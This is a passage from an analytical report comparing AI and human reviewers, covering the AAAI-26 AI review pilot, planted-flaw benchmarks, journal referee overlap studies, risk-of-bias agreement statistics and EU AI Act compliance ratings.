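The organisers invited authors, reviewers, senior committee members and area chairs to rate both kinds of review. Participation was voluntary, anonymous and unpaid, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025). Each questionnaire covered one review, and the organisers received 5,834 responses.

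| Respondents | Responses about AI reviews | Responses about human reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 |
| Senior committee members | 117 | 433 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 |
| **Total** | **2,009** | **3,825** |

The 2,009 responses can cover at most 9% of the AI reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and Biswas and colleagues compared the average ratings for nine statements. In the table, a positive number favours the AI reviews.

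| Statement about the review | Advantage of AI over human reviews |
| --- | --- |
| It accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raised points I had not considered | +0.61 |
| It gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| It gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| It was thorough | +0.48 |
| It gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| It made technical errors itself | −0.22 |
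| It overemphasised minor issues | −0.38 |

AI reviews also did better on the ninth statement, by a smaller margin. All nine differences were statistically significant, and the largest was two-thirds of the step from "neutral" to "agree". Respondents thus thought the AI reviews found more errors in the papers and also made more errors of their own. Both would follow if the AI raised more technical points than people did.

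Other questions were only about the AI reviews. The remaining respondents were neutral.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I expected AI reviews to be useful | 57.8% | 16.8% |
| The AI reviews at AAAI-26 were useful | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| AI reviews would be useful in future | 61.5% | 14.5% |
| This review showed abilities beyond what I expected from AI | 55.6% | 17.3% |
| It found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching (committee only) | 46.6% | 21.3% |
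| It overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught (committee only) | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper (committee only) | 13.8% | 55.6% |
| It raised important points that the human reviews omitted (authors only) | 34.4% | 37.6% |

In nearly half of their responses, committee members said the AI review had raised a concern that people would have struggled to find, but they reported changing their minds in only about one in seven. Many of those concerns were presumably correct but unimportant. The questionnaire also covered whether the AI reviews had done harm, but Biswas and colleagues give no percentages for this in their discussion of the results.

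### The faults people found

Respondents also left 320 usable written comments, which a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, sorted into themes. The most common complaint specific to the pilot was "Weak Big-Picture Judgment of Novelty, Significance, and Impact". The other four leading complaints were "Nitpicking and Overemphasis on Minor Issues", "Excessive Verbosity and Cognitive Overload", "Factual Errors and Misreadings", and "Shallow Contextual and Domain Understanding". One author, who was impressed overall, wrote that the review sometimes leaned toward "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". Respondents most often praised the AI for turning its criticisms into specific revisions.

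In Joanne's forum thread *AAAI First to Pilots AI-Assisted Peer Review, Stirring Global Academia*, a committee member who had read five of the AI reviews in full found them well organised and their citations largely legitimate. But the AI had treated a missing normalisation step as a technical flaw when it could have been a design choice. It had also implied that a paper's training method was a simpler, older algorithm, when it was an unusual version of a newer one. An area chair would need to know the subject and reread part of the paper to dismiss either objection, and a long review may contain dozens of objections.

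Poor judgment of significance is the most serious of these faults for the claim that the AI matched the experts. Many papers submitted to a selective conference contain no fatal error, so their acceptance depends on whether the idea is new and important. The system had a stage for assessing this, including a literature search, but people still complained about this fault more than any other.

### How far to trust the ratings

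The published averages for AI and human reviews are hard to compare because they come from different mixes of respondents. Authors supplied 29% of the responses about AI reviews but 65% of those about human reviews. If authors are harsher judges of all reviews, human reviews will look worse for that reason alone. For example, if authors rated all reviews 0.2 on average and committee members rated them 0.8, the AI reviews would average 0.22 higher without being any better. Biswas and colleagues also compared ratings within each group, which removes this distortion, and found that authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

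Everyone who rated the reviews knew which one was the AI's. Some people probably rated it lower because they opposed any use of AI in peer review, an objection that many of the written comments raised. Others may have rated it higher because they expected less of an AI. Only a blinded comparison would remove these effects.

The AI reviews' length probably helped their ratings. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports a randomised trial in which researchers padded ten reviews without adding content. Evaluators rated the padded versions higher. AAAI's respondents did complain that the AI reviews were too long, but a reader can find a review too long and still rate it as thorough.

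Authors also had a reason to resent the human reviews, which came with scores that could lead to a paper's rejection, while the AI review never recommended rejection. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* found that authors rate a review more kindly when it favours their paper. But at AAAI-26, authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected, so resentment over rejection can't be the whole explanation.

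The human reviews may also have been weaker than usual. AAAI received nearly 29,000 main-track submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and almost tripled its committee to more than 28,000 people. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that such growth means recruiting potentially less experienced reviewers. Beating the average review from such a committee is a lower standard than matching an established specialist.

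The subject also made the task easier for the model. AI papers are short, follow a common format and often have the same weaknesses, such as a missing comparison with a rival method. GPT-5's training data included a huge number of them. The respondents were AI researchers, who may be unusually willing to accept a machine's criticism. The good ratings are therefore only weak evidence of how well such a system would review a drug application.

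Finally, the people who built the system also evaluated it. Chad Jenkins and Matt Taylor, the program chairs who wrote *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (2026), co-wrote the study. This is a reason for caution, although the team published the unflattering results along with the good ones.

Better evidence comes from what people do with an AI review. In January 2026, another AI conference, ICML, let authors run their papers through Google's Paper Assistant Tool before submitting them. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that the tool reviewed about 4,500 papers and that 869 authors answered a survey. Among those whose papers included theory, 35.4% said the tool had found a significant gap that took them more than an hour to fix. Authors who spend an hour repairing a proof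 are generally convinced that it was flawed. Among those with experimental results, 31% ran new experiments, but this is weaker evidence because authors may run an experiment only to prevent a reviewer's complaint. These authors were volunteers, and Google researchers co-wrote the report, but the repairs are hard to explain by politeness or length.

NeurIPS has gone further and randomly assigned its 2026 reviewers, paper by paper, to work alone or with one of two versions of an AI assistant. Random assignment prevents volunteers from choosing the condition they prefer. But the experiment tests AI as an aid to reviewers, so it can't show whether a model could replace them.

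### Flaws planted in published papers

Biswas and colleagues also built a test of accuracy that doesn't depend on whether people like the reviews. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had GPT-5.4 edit the source files to introduce flaws, such as removing an important comparison from the experiments or misinterpreting the data. This produced 783 altered papers, each with one known flaw.

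The full system and a model given a single review prompt each reviewed every altered paper. GPT-5.4 judged whether each review had caught the flaw. A catch counted only if the review identified the specific error and GPT-5.4 pointed to the passage that did so. The table also gives results for the stage of the system aimed at each kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Number planted | Single prompt | Targeted stage | Full system |
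| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| **All** | **783** | **43%** | **61%** | **64%** |

The full system caught 500 flaws and the single prompt caught 336. A polite tone or a prestigious label couldn't have raised either count, and padding could have done so only if it included the right objection. The test therefore shows that the AI reviews did more than please their readers.

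The test leaves other doubts unresolved. All the papers were about AI, so it doesn't address other subjects. It measures recall and doesn't penalize false or trivial objections, which were the AI's main weakness in the survey. Nobody gave the altered papers to human reviewers, so 64% might be better or worse than a typical expert's score.

Many of the planted flaws were also too minor to matter. Two people independently inspected 35 of them and agreed that 22 were real errors a reviewer should raise and nine were too small to mention. They disagreed about the other four. If 63% of all 783 flaws were likewise real, the system's recall on real flaws could be from about 43% to 100%, depending on which ones it missed. The figure for correctness is the most reliable, because both inspectors accepted six of the seven correctness flaws they examined, but only three of seven for presentation and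 the same for significance. The judging was more reliable than the planted flaws. Two other people checked 40 of GPT-5.4's verdicts and agreed with 39.

The test may also leak answers, because the unaltered papers are online and the system's significance stage can search the web. Finding the original would make a planted flaw much easier to spot. The evaluators could check the search logs for this, or repeat the test with search switched off.

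### Crediting the model or the procedure

The same benchmark makes it harder to infer from good reviews that a model is intelligent. If the single prompt went to GPT-5, as seems likely, the same model caught 43% of the flaws when asked for a review and 64% when it followed a procedure that people had designed. In that case, the designers seem to deserve some of the credit for the higher figure.

A defender can point to the story stage, which found 67% of the story flaws while the single prompt found 35%. This stage had no code to run and no web search, just narrower instructions, so the model evidently could recognise these flaws and only needed to be told where to look. AAAI's guidelines gave human reviewers similar help, telling them to ask whether the paper's story was clear, whether the results supported the claims and whether the comparisons were appropriate. A reviewer who finds a flaw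 by following these guidelines still gets credit for finding it.

The opposing view is that an experienced referee doesn't need the guidelines and will check the proofs, look up related work and reread the draft without being told. In the pilot, people decided that all these steps were necessary. They also noticed that GPT-5 was misreading equations, and gave it a second copy of each paper to fix the problem. Knowing how to go about an unfamiliar job is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, and here the designers supplied much of that knowledge. On Chollet's definition, their contribution would count as prior knowledge built into the system, which would be a reason to give its performance less weight.

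Both sides are partly right because they are answering different questions. An evaluator deciding whether an AI review can match an expert's should credit the whole system, since that is what a conference would use. But the five stages were designed for conference papers and would help little with a different task, such as preparing a tax return. Evidence of generality has to come from what the model can do when nobody has worked out the procedure in advance.

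The AAAI benchmark can't separate these contributions because the full system differs from the single prompt in several ways. It has more detailed instructions, code, web search, a second look at its own draft and at least eight model calls instead of one. Most of the improvement seems to come from the targeted instructions, since the targeted stages alone reached 61%. But the later stages received the earlier ones' results, so their scores don't completely isolate the effect of the instructions. Compiling the review could also lose findings. In the significance category, the targeted stage caught 82 flaws and the final review only 69, although dropping some of them may have been reasonable if they were as trivial as the human inspectors thought.

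*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a better design for this purpose, with twelve systems that reviewed the same papers. Some differ only in the prompt. Others share a prompt but differ in whether Claude Opus 4.7 answers once or works as an agent that can run code, read files and fetch cited papers. A third comparison keeps the instructions the same and adds a fixed set of specialist agents that must all run. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the specialist agents, because that system also combines models from three companies.

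The comparison between a single answer and an agent is the most relevant to general intelligence, because the agent can choose its own steps. An evaluator could extend it by asking an agent to devise its own procedure for reviewing a kind of document that nobody has built a review system for, such as an application to license a new type of bridge bearing. If the agent's reviews were about as good as those from a procedure that bridge engineers had designed, their quality would come mostly from the model.

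## AI and human reviews of journal manuscripts

The tests at AAAI-26 did not score human reviewers on the planted flaws, and every paper was about AI. Comparisons of AI and human reviews of journal manuscripts can fill both gaps, because journals cover every science and some publish their referees' reports.

### The first large comparison

In *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from 15 journals in the Nature family and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, then measured how often its points matched the human referees'. The first version appeared in October 2023, so the results describe a very old model, but later researchers still use much the same method.

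A program extracted the text of each paper, and GPT-4 outlined a review with reasons to accept, reasons to reject and suggested improvements. A language model then split every human and AI review into separate comments and matched those in different reviews that meant the same thing. GPT-4's overlap with a referee is the share of its comments that the referee also made (its precision). The human figures below are adjusted for the number of comments.

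| Papers | GPT-4's overlap with one referee | One referee's overlap with another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nature-family journals | 30.9% | 28.6% |
| ICLR | 39.2% | 35.3% |
| eLife, a life-science journal | 32.1% | 30.6% |

GPT-4's recall was less impressive. It raised 11% of the points that only one Nature-family referee had made and 32% of those that three or more had made. Liang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that GPT-4 finds the major issues, but points that several referees make may be the obvious ones. On ICLR papers, GPT-4's overlap with human reviewers and the overlap between humans were both highest for rejected papers, probably because bad papers have obvious flaws.

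To test whether GPT-4's criticism was generic, Liang and colleagues swapped its comments on each paper for its comments on another paper from the same journal and category. Overlap with the referees' comments fell from 30.9% to 0.4% for journal papers and from 39.2% to 3.9% for ICLR papers. This shows that GPT-4 was not giving every paper the same review, but it could still have been adapting stock objections to each paper's topic. For a paper about video, for example, "test this on more data" becomes "test this on longer videos", which would match a referee of that paper but not referees of other papers. An evaluator could check for this by giving the model only the title and abstract and measuring how much of the overlap remains.

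Liang and colleagues also had 308 researchers rate GPT-4's comments on their own papers. In a much-quoted result, 82.4% found the comments more helpful than at least some human feedback, but this includes the 41.9% of respondents who found them less helpful than many human reviews.

### Why referees rarely agree

An overlap of 29% between two qualified people who read the same paper is very low. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found a similar overlap in a later set of Nature-family papers, where a second referee raised only 26% of the first one's criticisms. Reviewers also often disagree about which papers to accept. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions to the NeurIPS conference. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers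 that the other had accepted. A committee that accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have rejected about three-quarters of those, so the committees agreed more than chance would predict, but luck still decided many cases.

Low agreement between human referees makes it easy for a model to match them. GPT-4's comments overlapped with a referee's as much as two referees' comments overlapped with each other, even though any one referee had raised fewer than a third of GPT-4's points. This overlap does not measure whether GPT-4's other points were any good.

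Low agreement also means that a reviewer can be useful without matching anyone. Suppose a statistician objects that a trial's analysis ignores the patients who dropped out, and a cardiologist objects that no doctor would prescribe the dose. Both are right, but their overlap is zero, and an editor would invite both because they notice different problems. Two lazy referees who each ask only for a larger sample have an overlap of 100%. Overlap with human reviewers, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how good a model's reviews are, and someone has to judge the criticisms themselves.

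### Coverage and length

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the overlap test with GPT-5 and two models that anyone can download, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL. They used 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and 31 papers that *Nature Communications* accepted, in the versions the referees had seen. They switched off web search so that the models couldn't find the original reviews.

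GPT-5 raised 52% of the human referees' criticisms at ICLR and 33% at *Nature Communications*, while a single human referee raised 27% and 14% of the other referees' criticisms. But GPT-5's typical review contained 36 separate points, compared with 11 for a human's, and its ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454. When Fichtl and colleagues cut each review to the number of points an average referee makes, GPT-5 did about as well as the humans.

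They made the cut by averaging over random selections of points, whereas a referee with room for only eleven would pick the best eleven. If GPT-5 ranks its own points well, the adjusted figure undersells it. There is some sign that its attention goes to the right places, since it raised 46% of the human criticisms classed as essential but only 12% of the minor ones. (GPT-5.5 did the classing, from the referees' wording alone.)

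Extra comments take up authors' time. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, points out that journal authors normally have to answer every comment, and describes seeing an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper. A laboratory may also need months to run an experiment that a model requested in seconds. New experiments or analyses made up 61% of GPT-5's recommendations and 36% of those from human reviewers, who more often asked for an explanation or a rewrite.

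The amount of generic criticism varied widely between models. Fichtl and colleagues searched the ICLR reviews for stock complaints, such as a call for more real-world data. The most common complaint appeared in 37 of Llama's 50 reviews, while no complaint appeared in more than eight of GPT-5's.

### Whether the criticisms are right

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. Some criticisms came from the journals' referees, and the others came from AI agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could open the supplementary files, read the authors' code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites.

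A scientist from the relevant subfield first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance and then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism that got the top mark on all three counted as "fully positive". The scientists also picked the best and worst human referees for each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Fully positive |
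| --- | --- | --- |
| Best human referee | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human referee | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best referee, but their correct criticisms were more often important. GPT-5.2's lead on fully positive criticisms is statistically significant, and the other two models are level with the best human. This is the best evidence so far that models can match expert referees, because the judges were human specialists, the papers came from outside AI research, and the models were compared with the best referee each paper had.

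However, the agents could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. This limit probably raised the AI's percentages, because a referee who adds four remarks about typos to five good criticisms scores worse than one who stops at five. Kim and colleagues nevertheless regard the limit as a handicap for the AI. In total, the best human referees earned 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 earned 259. An author who wants to know everything wrong with a paper would still get about twice as much from the best human, though GPT-5.2 might have closed some of that gap without the limit. The scientists also knew which reviews were the AI's. When asked about whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the best referee in 49% of cases.

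About a quarter of the AI criticisms did not match any point in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Counting them all as mistakes would therefore have badly understated the models' accuracy, at least on these papers.

In their written comments, the experts complained most often that the AI didn't know what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for leaving out details that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but the expert replied that CERN, the physics laboratory, keeps them internally and nobody expects authors to publish them. In other cases the AI said something was missing when it was there. Claude criticised a study of future air pollution for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper explains the correction in an equation and several lines of text.

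The experts most often praised the models for checking statistics and reading code. GPT-5.2 compared one paper's central equation with the authors' program and found that readers couldn't tell which of two versions the authors had used. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long. Much of this advantage seems to come from doing tedious checks that human referees lack the patience for, mainly because they have other work to do.

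### What editors prefer

Editors' ratings mostly favour the AI. At the 2025 Peer Review Congress, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues presented early results from *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, which compares five models with human reviewers at BMJ Group journals. An experienced editor rated each review on eight questions, using a five-point scale. The models scored higher on identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 against 2.70), on comments about writing, tables and figures (3.72 against 1.80), and on constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00). They conclude that the models matched or exceeded people on "a few key dimensions", so the advantage evidently didn't extend to all eight questions.

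These results cover only five submissions, with 25 AI reviews and ten human ones, so a couple of poor referees could account for much of the difference. The researchers plan to cover 200 submissions to four journals, add a second editor and survey the authors. The full results don't seem to have come out yet.

King and Worthington make the strongest case for the AI. They took 124 draft papers and 134 reviews from a Harvard-run service that pays carefully chosen academics to comment on colleagues' drafts, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same drafts. GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews with their authorship hidden. It ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on which aspect of the reviews was being compared. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred the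 AI review in a large majority of cases. King and Worthington report that the rate of incorrect claims in the AI reviews was about a third of the rate in the human reviews, and that the AI invented no sources.

In a survey, 88% of the authors who responded rated their human reviews as high or very high quality, so beating these reviews is more impressive than beating the average referee's. Li doubts both the AI judges and the editors, arguing that AIs think alike and that editors who haven't studied a paper closely can't assess a review's depth. King and Worthington tested whether style biased the judges by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style.

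Other evidence suggests that AI judges are too generous. Kim and colleagues built an automated version of their test, with an AI replacing the scientists. The AI passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, whereas the scientists had passed 60%. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 rate reviews out of seven. It gave its own ICLR reviews 6.7 and the human reviews 3.5. It also gave Llama's reviews 3.5, even though they contained stock complaints.

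Some comparisons favour human reviewers. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which the human reports contained more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. Li cites another study in which authors preferred the human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

### Novelty and variety

To judge whether a paper is new, a referee has to know what others have already done. GPT-4 commented on novelty about a tenth as often as the ICLR referees did. Other models often mention novelty without assessing it. Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, gave 300 ophthalmology manuscripts to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model used the word "novelty" in at least 70% of its reviews, but neither cited any earlier papers. Both also recommended a surgical technique that the human referees had rejected,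 largely because it cost more than the standard operation and had no clear benefit over it.

Those are 2024 models working without a literature search. Newer ones do better but may still be behind on this point. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which no system consistently matched a balanced human baseline across novelty, flaw-finding and ranking major issues. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, three models from late 2025 agreed moderately well with experts on the overall quality of research abstracts but were much less reliable on the more subjective criteria.

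AI reviewers also resemble one another far more than human referees do. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers, and found that both made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AIs and 3% of pairs from two humans. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) calls this a "hivemind effect" and looks for it across all 21 subject areas of ICLR 2026. An editor who replaces one of three referees with a model loses little variety, but one who replaces all three gets something closer to one opinion repeated. Agreement among three AI reviewers about a flaw is also weaker evidence that the flaw is real than agreement among three people.

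### Recommending a decision

The older models rarely recommended rejection. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each recommended rejecting 2% of the ophthalmology manuscripts, while the human referees recommended rejecting 73%. GPT-5's scores at ICLR were still too high, averaging 6.8 out of 10 against the referees' 4.3. But GPT-5 ranked the papers in roughly the same order as the referees did, with a correlation of 0.62 between its scores and the average human ones. A stricter cut-off could therefore correct GPT-5's leniency, but it wouldn't work for Llama, which gave accepted papers an average of 8.00 and rejected ones 8.03.

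*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 accepted and 20 rejected manuscripts from a cardiology journal. Each manuscript received one AI review, from Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Two investigators put all the reviews into one format to hide their origin, and two editors rated the AI reviews higher on average. The AI's recommendation agreed with the journal's decision for 67.5% of the manuscripts, compared with 71.9% for the majority view of the human referees.

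With only 40 manuscripts, the AI's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52%, barely better than a coin toss, to 80%. The human rate is inflated because the editor had read those referees' advice before deciding. The AI may also have had an advantage, because all 40 papers, including the rejected ones, have since been published somewhere, and it worked in a mode that searches the web and may have come across some of them.

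The AI also agreed with individual referees more often (87%) than the referees agreed with each other (80%). *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that on 504 ICLR papers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer to the average of the human scores than a held-out referee's were. A reviewer can achieve this without better judgment than the referees, just by avoiding extreme scores. One who gave every paper the same middling score would seldom be far from the average, whereas real referees often are. Claude did distinguish between papers, though. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time.

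AI reviewers are worse at finer distinctions between papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three models on 300 ICLR submissions. Human scores separated the papers chosen for a talk from those that got only a poster, but none of the models' scores did, and the models used a narrower range of scores. When a journal receives more sound papers than it can publish, the editor's main task is to pick out the exceptional ones. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can do the referee's job of improving papers, but would leave publication decisions to an accountable editor with human reviewers they trust.

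## Assessments against a fixed checklist

A journal referee has to decide what to look for in a paper, and then whether it is there. Other expert reviewers start from written criteria and rate each one in turn. Researchers who pool clinical trials rate every trial for bias this way, and lawyers judge whether a product complies with each article of a law. Ratings are easier to compare than open-ended reviews, because nobody has to decide whether two differently worded comments make the same point. (GPT-4o's assessments of trial plans against FDA guidance were also of this kind, but nobody compared them with experts' assessments.)

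### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who rate most trials "low risk" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, give the formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the two reviewers agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same mix of ratings at random. Perfect agreement has a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance has a kappa of 0.

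Suppose two reviewers rate 100 trials as high or low risk and agree on 84. If each rates half the trials high, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.68. But if each rates only ten trials high, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.11. Raw agreement is still 84%, but the reviewers rated only two of the same trials high. By convention, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect".

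Kappa can also mislead when nearly all ratings are the same. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026), two experienced reviewers rated 128 papers and gave identical ratings 81% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14. GPT-5-mini matched the reviewers' final agreed ratings 65% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. The model therefore looks better than a second human by kappa but clearly worse by raw agreement. Some researchers prefer Gwet's coefficient because lopsided ratings distort it less.

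### Bias in clinical trials

A trial is at risk of bias if something in its design or conduct could have distorted the result, such as doctors knowing which patients would get the drug. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, has produced two standard tools for rating this risk. The older one, RoB 1, covers seven kinds of problem. Its successor, RoB 2, covers five, each with questions and rules for turning the answers into a rating.

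*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on RoB 1 and RoB 2 between March and May 2025. The preregistered study compared the models' ratings with published ratings for 100 trials from Cochrane reviews that used RoB 1 and 100 trials from RoB 2 analyses in leading medical journals.

| Model | Kappa on RoB 1 | Kappa on RoB 2 |
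| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The models' RoB 2 scores were very low, but only slightly below the agreement between human reviewers. Nyrhi and colleagues note that trained reviewers typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other on this tool. Matching that would prove little, because a model that assigned its ratings at random would score about zero and be nearly as close to the human range as these models were.

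The models were mostly too strict. When o3 rated a trial as high risk on RoB 2, the published reviewers had done so only 38% of the time. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated the RoB 2 assessments, each model's kappa with its own earlier ratings was between 0.34 and 0.52.

One item is whether the investigators reported only the results they liked. To judge this, a reviewer has to compare the article with the trial's protocol, the plan written beforehand. The models failed to retrieve public protocols even after finding the registration numbers. When Nyrhi and colleagues substituted the human rating wherever a model had marked a trial down for a missing protocol, kappa on this item rose as high as 0.96. Copying the human ratings was bound to raise it, though. Agreement on the overall rating barely improved, so missing protocols can't explain most of the models'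 strictness.

*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) provides a better human comparison. In spring 2025, o3 applied RoB 2 to 50 trials, and a panel of three people rated the same trials without seeing the published ratings. The table shows the kappa between o3 and the panel, and between the published ratings and the panel.

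| Item | o3 | Published reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomisation | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Departures from the intended treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Selective reporting | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| **Overall rating** | **0.23** | **0.36** |

On three of the five items, o3 was closer to the panel than the published reviewers were, although with only 50 trials all these differences could be luck. It did worst on departures from the intended treatment, where a reviewer must decide whether the question is about being assigned a treatment or sticking to it, and then whether the patients who didn't stick to it could have changed the result. People find this item hard too, and Gandhi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agreement between experienced reviewers on it was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.04).

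These disagreements came more from weighing the same facts differently than from misreading the articles. When Lai and colleagues compared o3-mini-high's ratings of 29 trials with Cochrane's, they found 74 discrepancies. In 55 of them, the model had extracted the same key facts as the reviewers but drawn a different conclusion. Adam and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the passages that human reviewers had picked out, so it didn't have to find the facts itself. It still matched the reviewers' agreed rating only 28% of the time on whether the people studied were representative, compared with 90% on whether the researchers had measured the outcome accurately.

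All these models are now old, and some were small even for their time. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, an August 2026 study of papers on microbes and cancer, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro understood specialised methods well enough for this work, but that their smaller versions sometimes misread the terminology.

### What a rheumatology paper reports

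STROBE is a 22-item list of what a report on an observational study should contain. In an observational study, researchers follow people without assigning them a treatment. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared four sets of STROBE answers for 17 rheumatology papers: one from the papers' own authors, one from five human reviewers of varying seniority, one from ChatGPT-5.2 and one from Gemini 3 Pro. Both models produced their answers on 10 January 2026. Each answer was "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

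Overall agreement was 85%, with a Gwet coefficient of 0.83. Both models agreed perfectly with every human reviewer and the authors on whether the paper had an informative abstract, stated its objectives and discussed its limitations. Nearly every published paper does these things, so a program that always answered "yes" would do well on these items.

Agreement was much lower on some questions of method. On whether the paper explained how it dealt with patients who dropped out, Gemini's coefficient with the senior reviewer was −0.25, worse than chance. The two models also agreed with each other more than with the human reviewers on whether the paper reported the cut-offs used to divide measurements such as age into groups. Bilgin and colleagues suggest that the models took the wording literally, whereas an experienced reviewer can often work out from a table or flowchart what happened to the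 missing patients.

But the prompt had told the models not to infer anything the paper didn't state, and to answer "no" if the information was implicit or incomplete. Gandhi and colleagues gave o3 a similar instruction and suspect that it caused much of the model's strictness. A model that answers "no" under these rules may be unable to infer what a paper implies, or may just be following instructions. Repeating the test with permission to infer would be an obvious way to check.

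Models are sometimes also too lenient. *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* describes GPT-4o giving trials credit for proper randomisation because they took place at a well-known hospital, even when the article didn't explain how the investigators had concealed the assignments. An expert has to know which omissions are safe to fill in. A hospital's reputation is poor evidence of concealment, but a reviewer can reasonably judge dropouts from a flowchart that accounts for every patient.

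### Compliance with the EU AI Act

Legal criteria are often vaguer than medical ones. Five articles of the EU's AI Act require developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge compliance with these articles as lawyers do. They had GPT-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, steering about two-thirds of them towards a subtle violation. Six people with legal training rated the excerpts from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three people rating each excerpt. Ten models, given the text of the relevant article, rated the excerpts on the same scale.

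Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a kappa of 0.86 against the median expert rating. It matched the median on 60% of the excerpts and was more than one point away on only seven. GPT-5 scored 0.85, and o3-mini came last with 0.62.

These figures can't be compared with the medical ones. Marino and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which gives most of the credit for a near miss and counts a one-point disagreement only a sixteenth as much as a four-point one. The lawyers also used the whole scale, so chance agreement was low. Finally, the median of three opinions varies less than a single expert's opinion, so it is easier to match.

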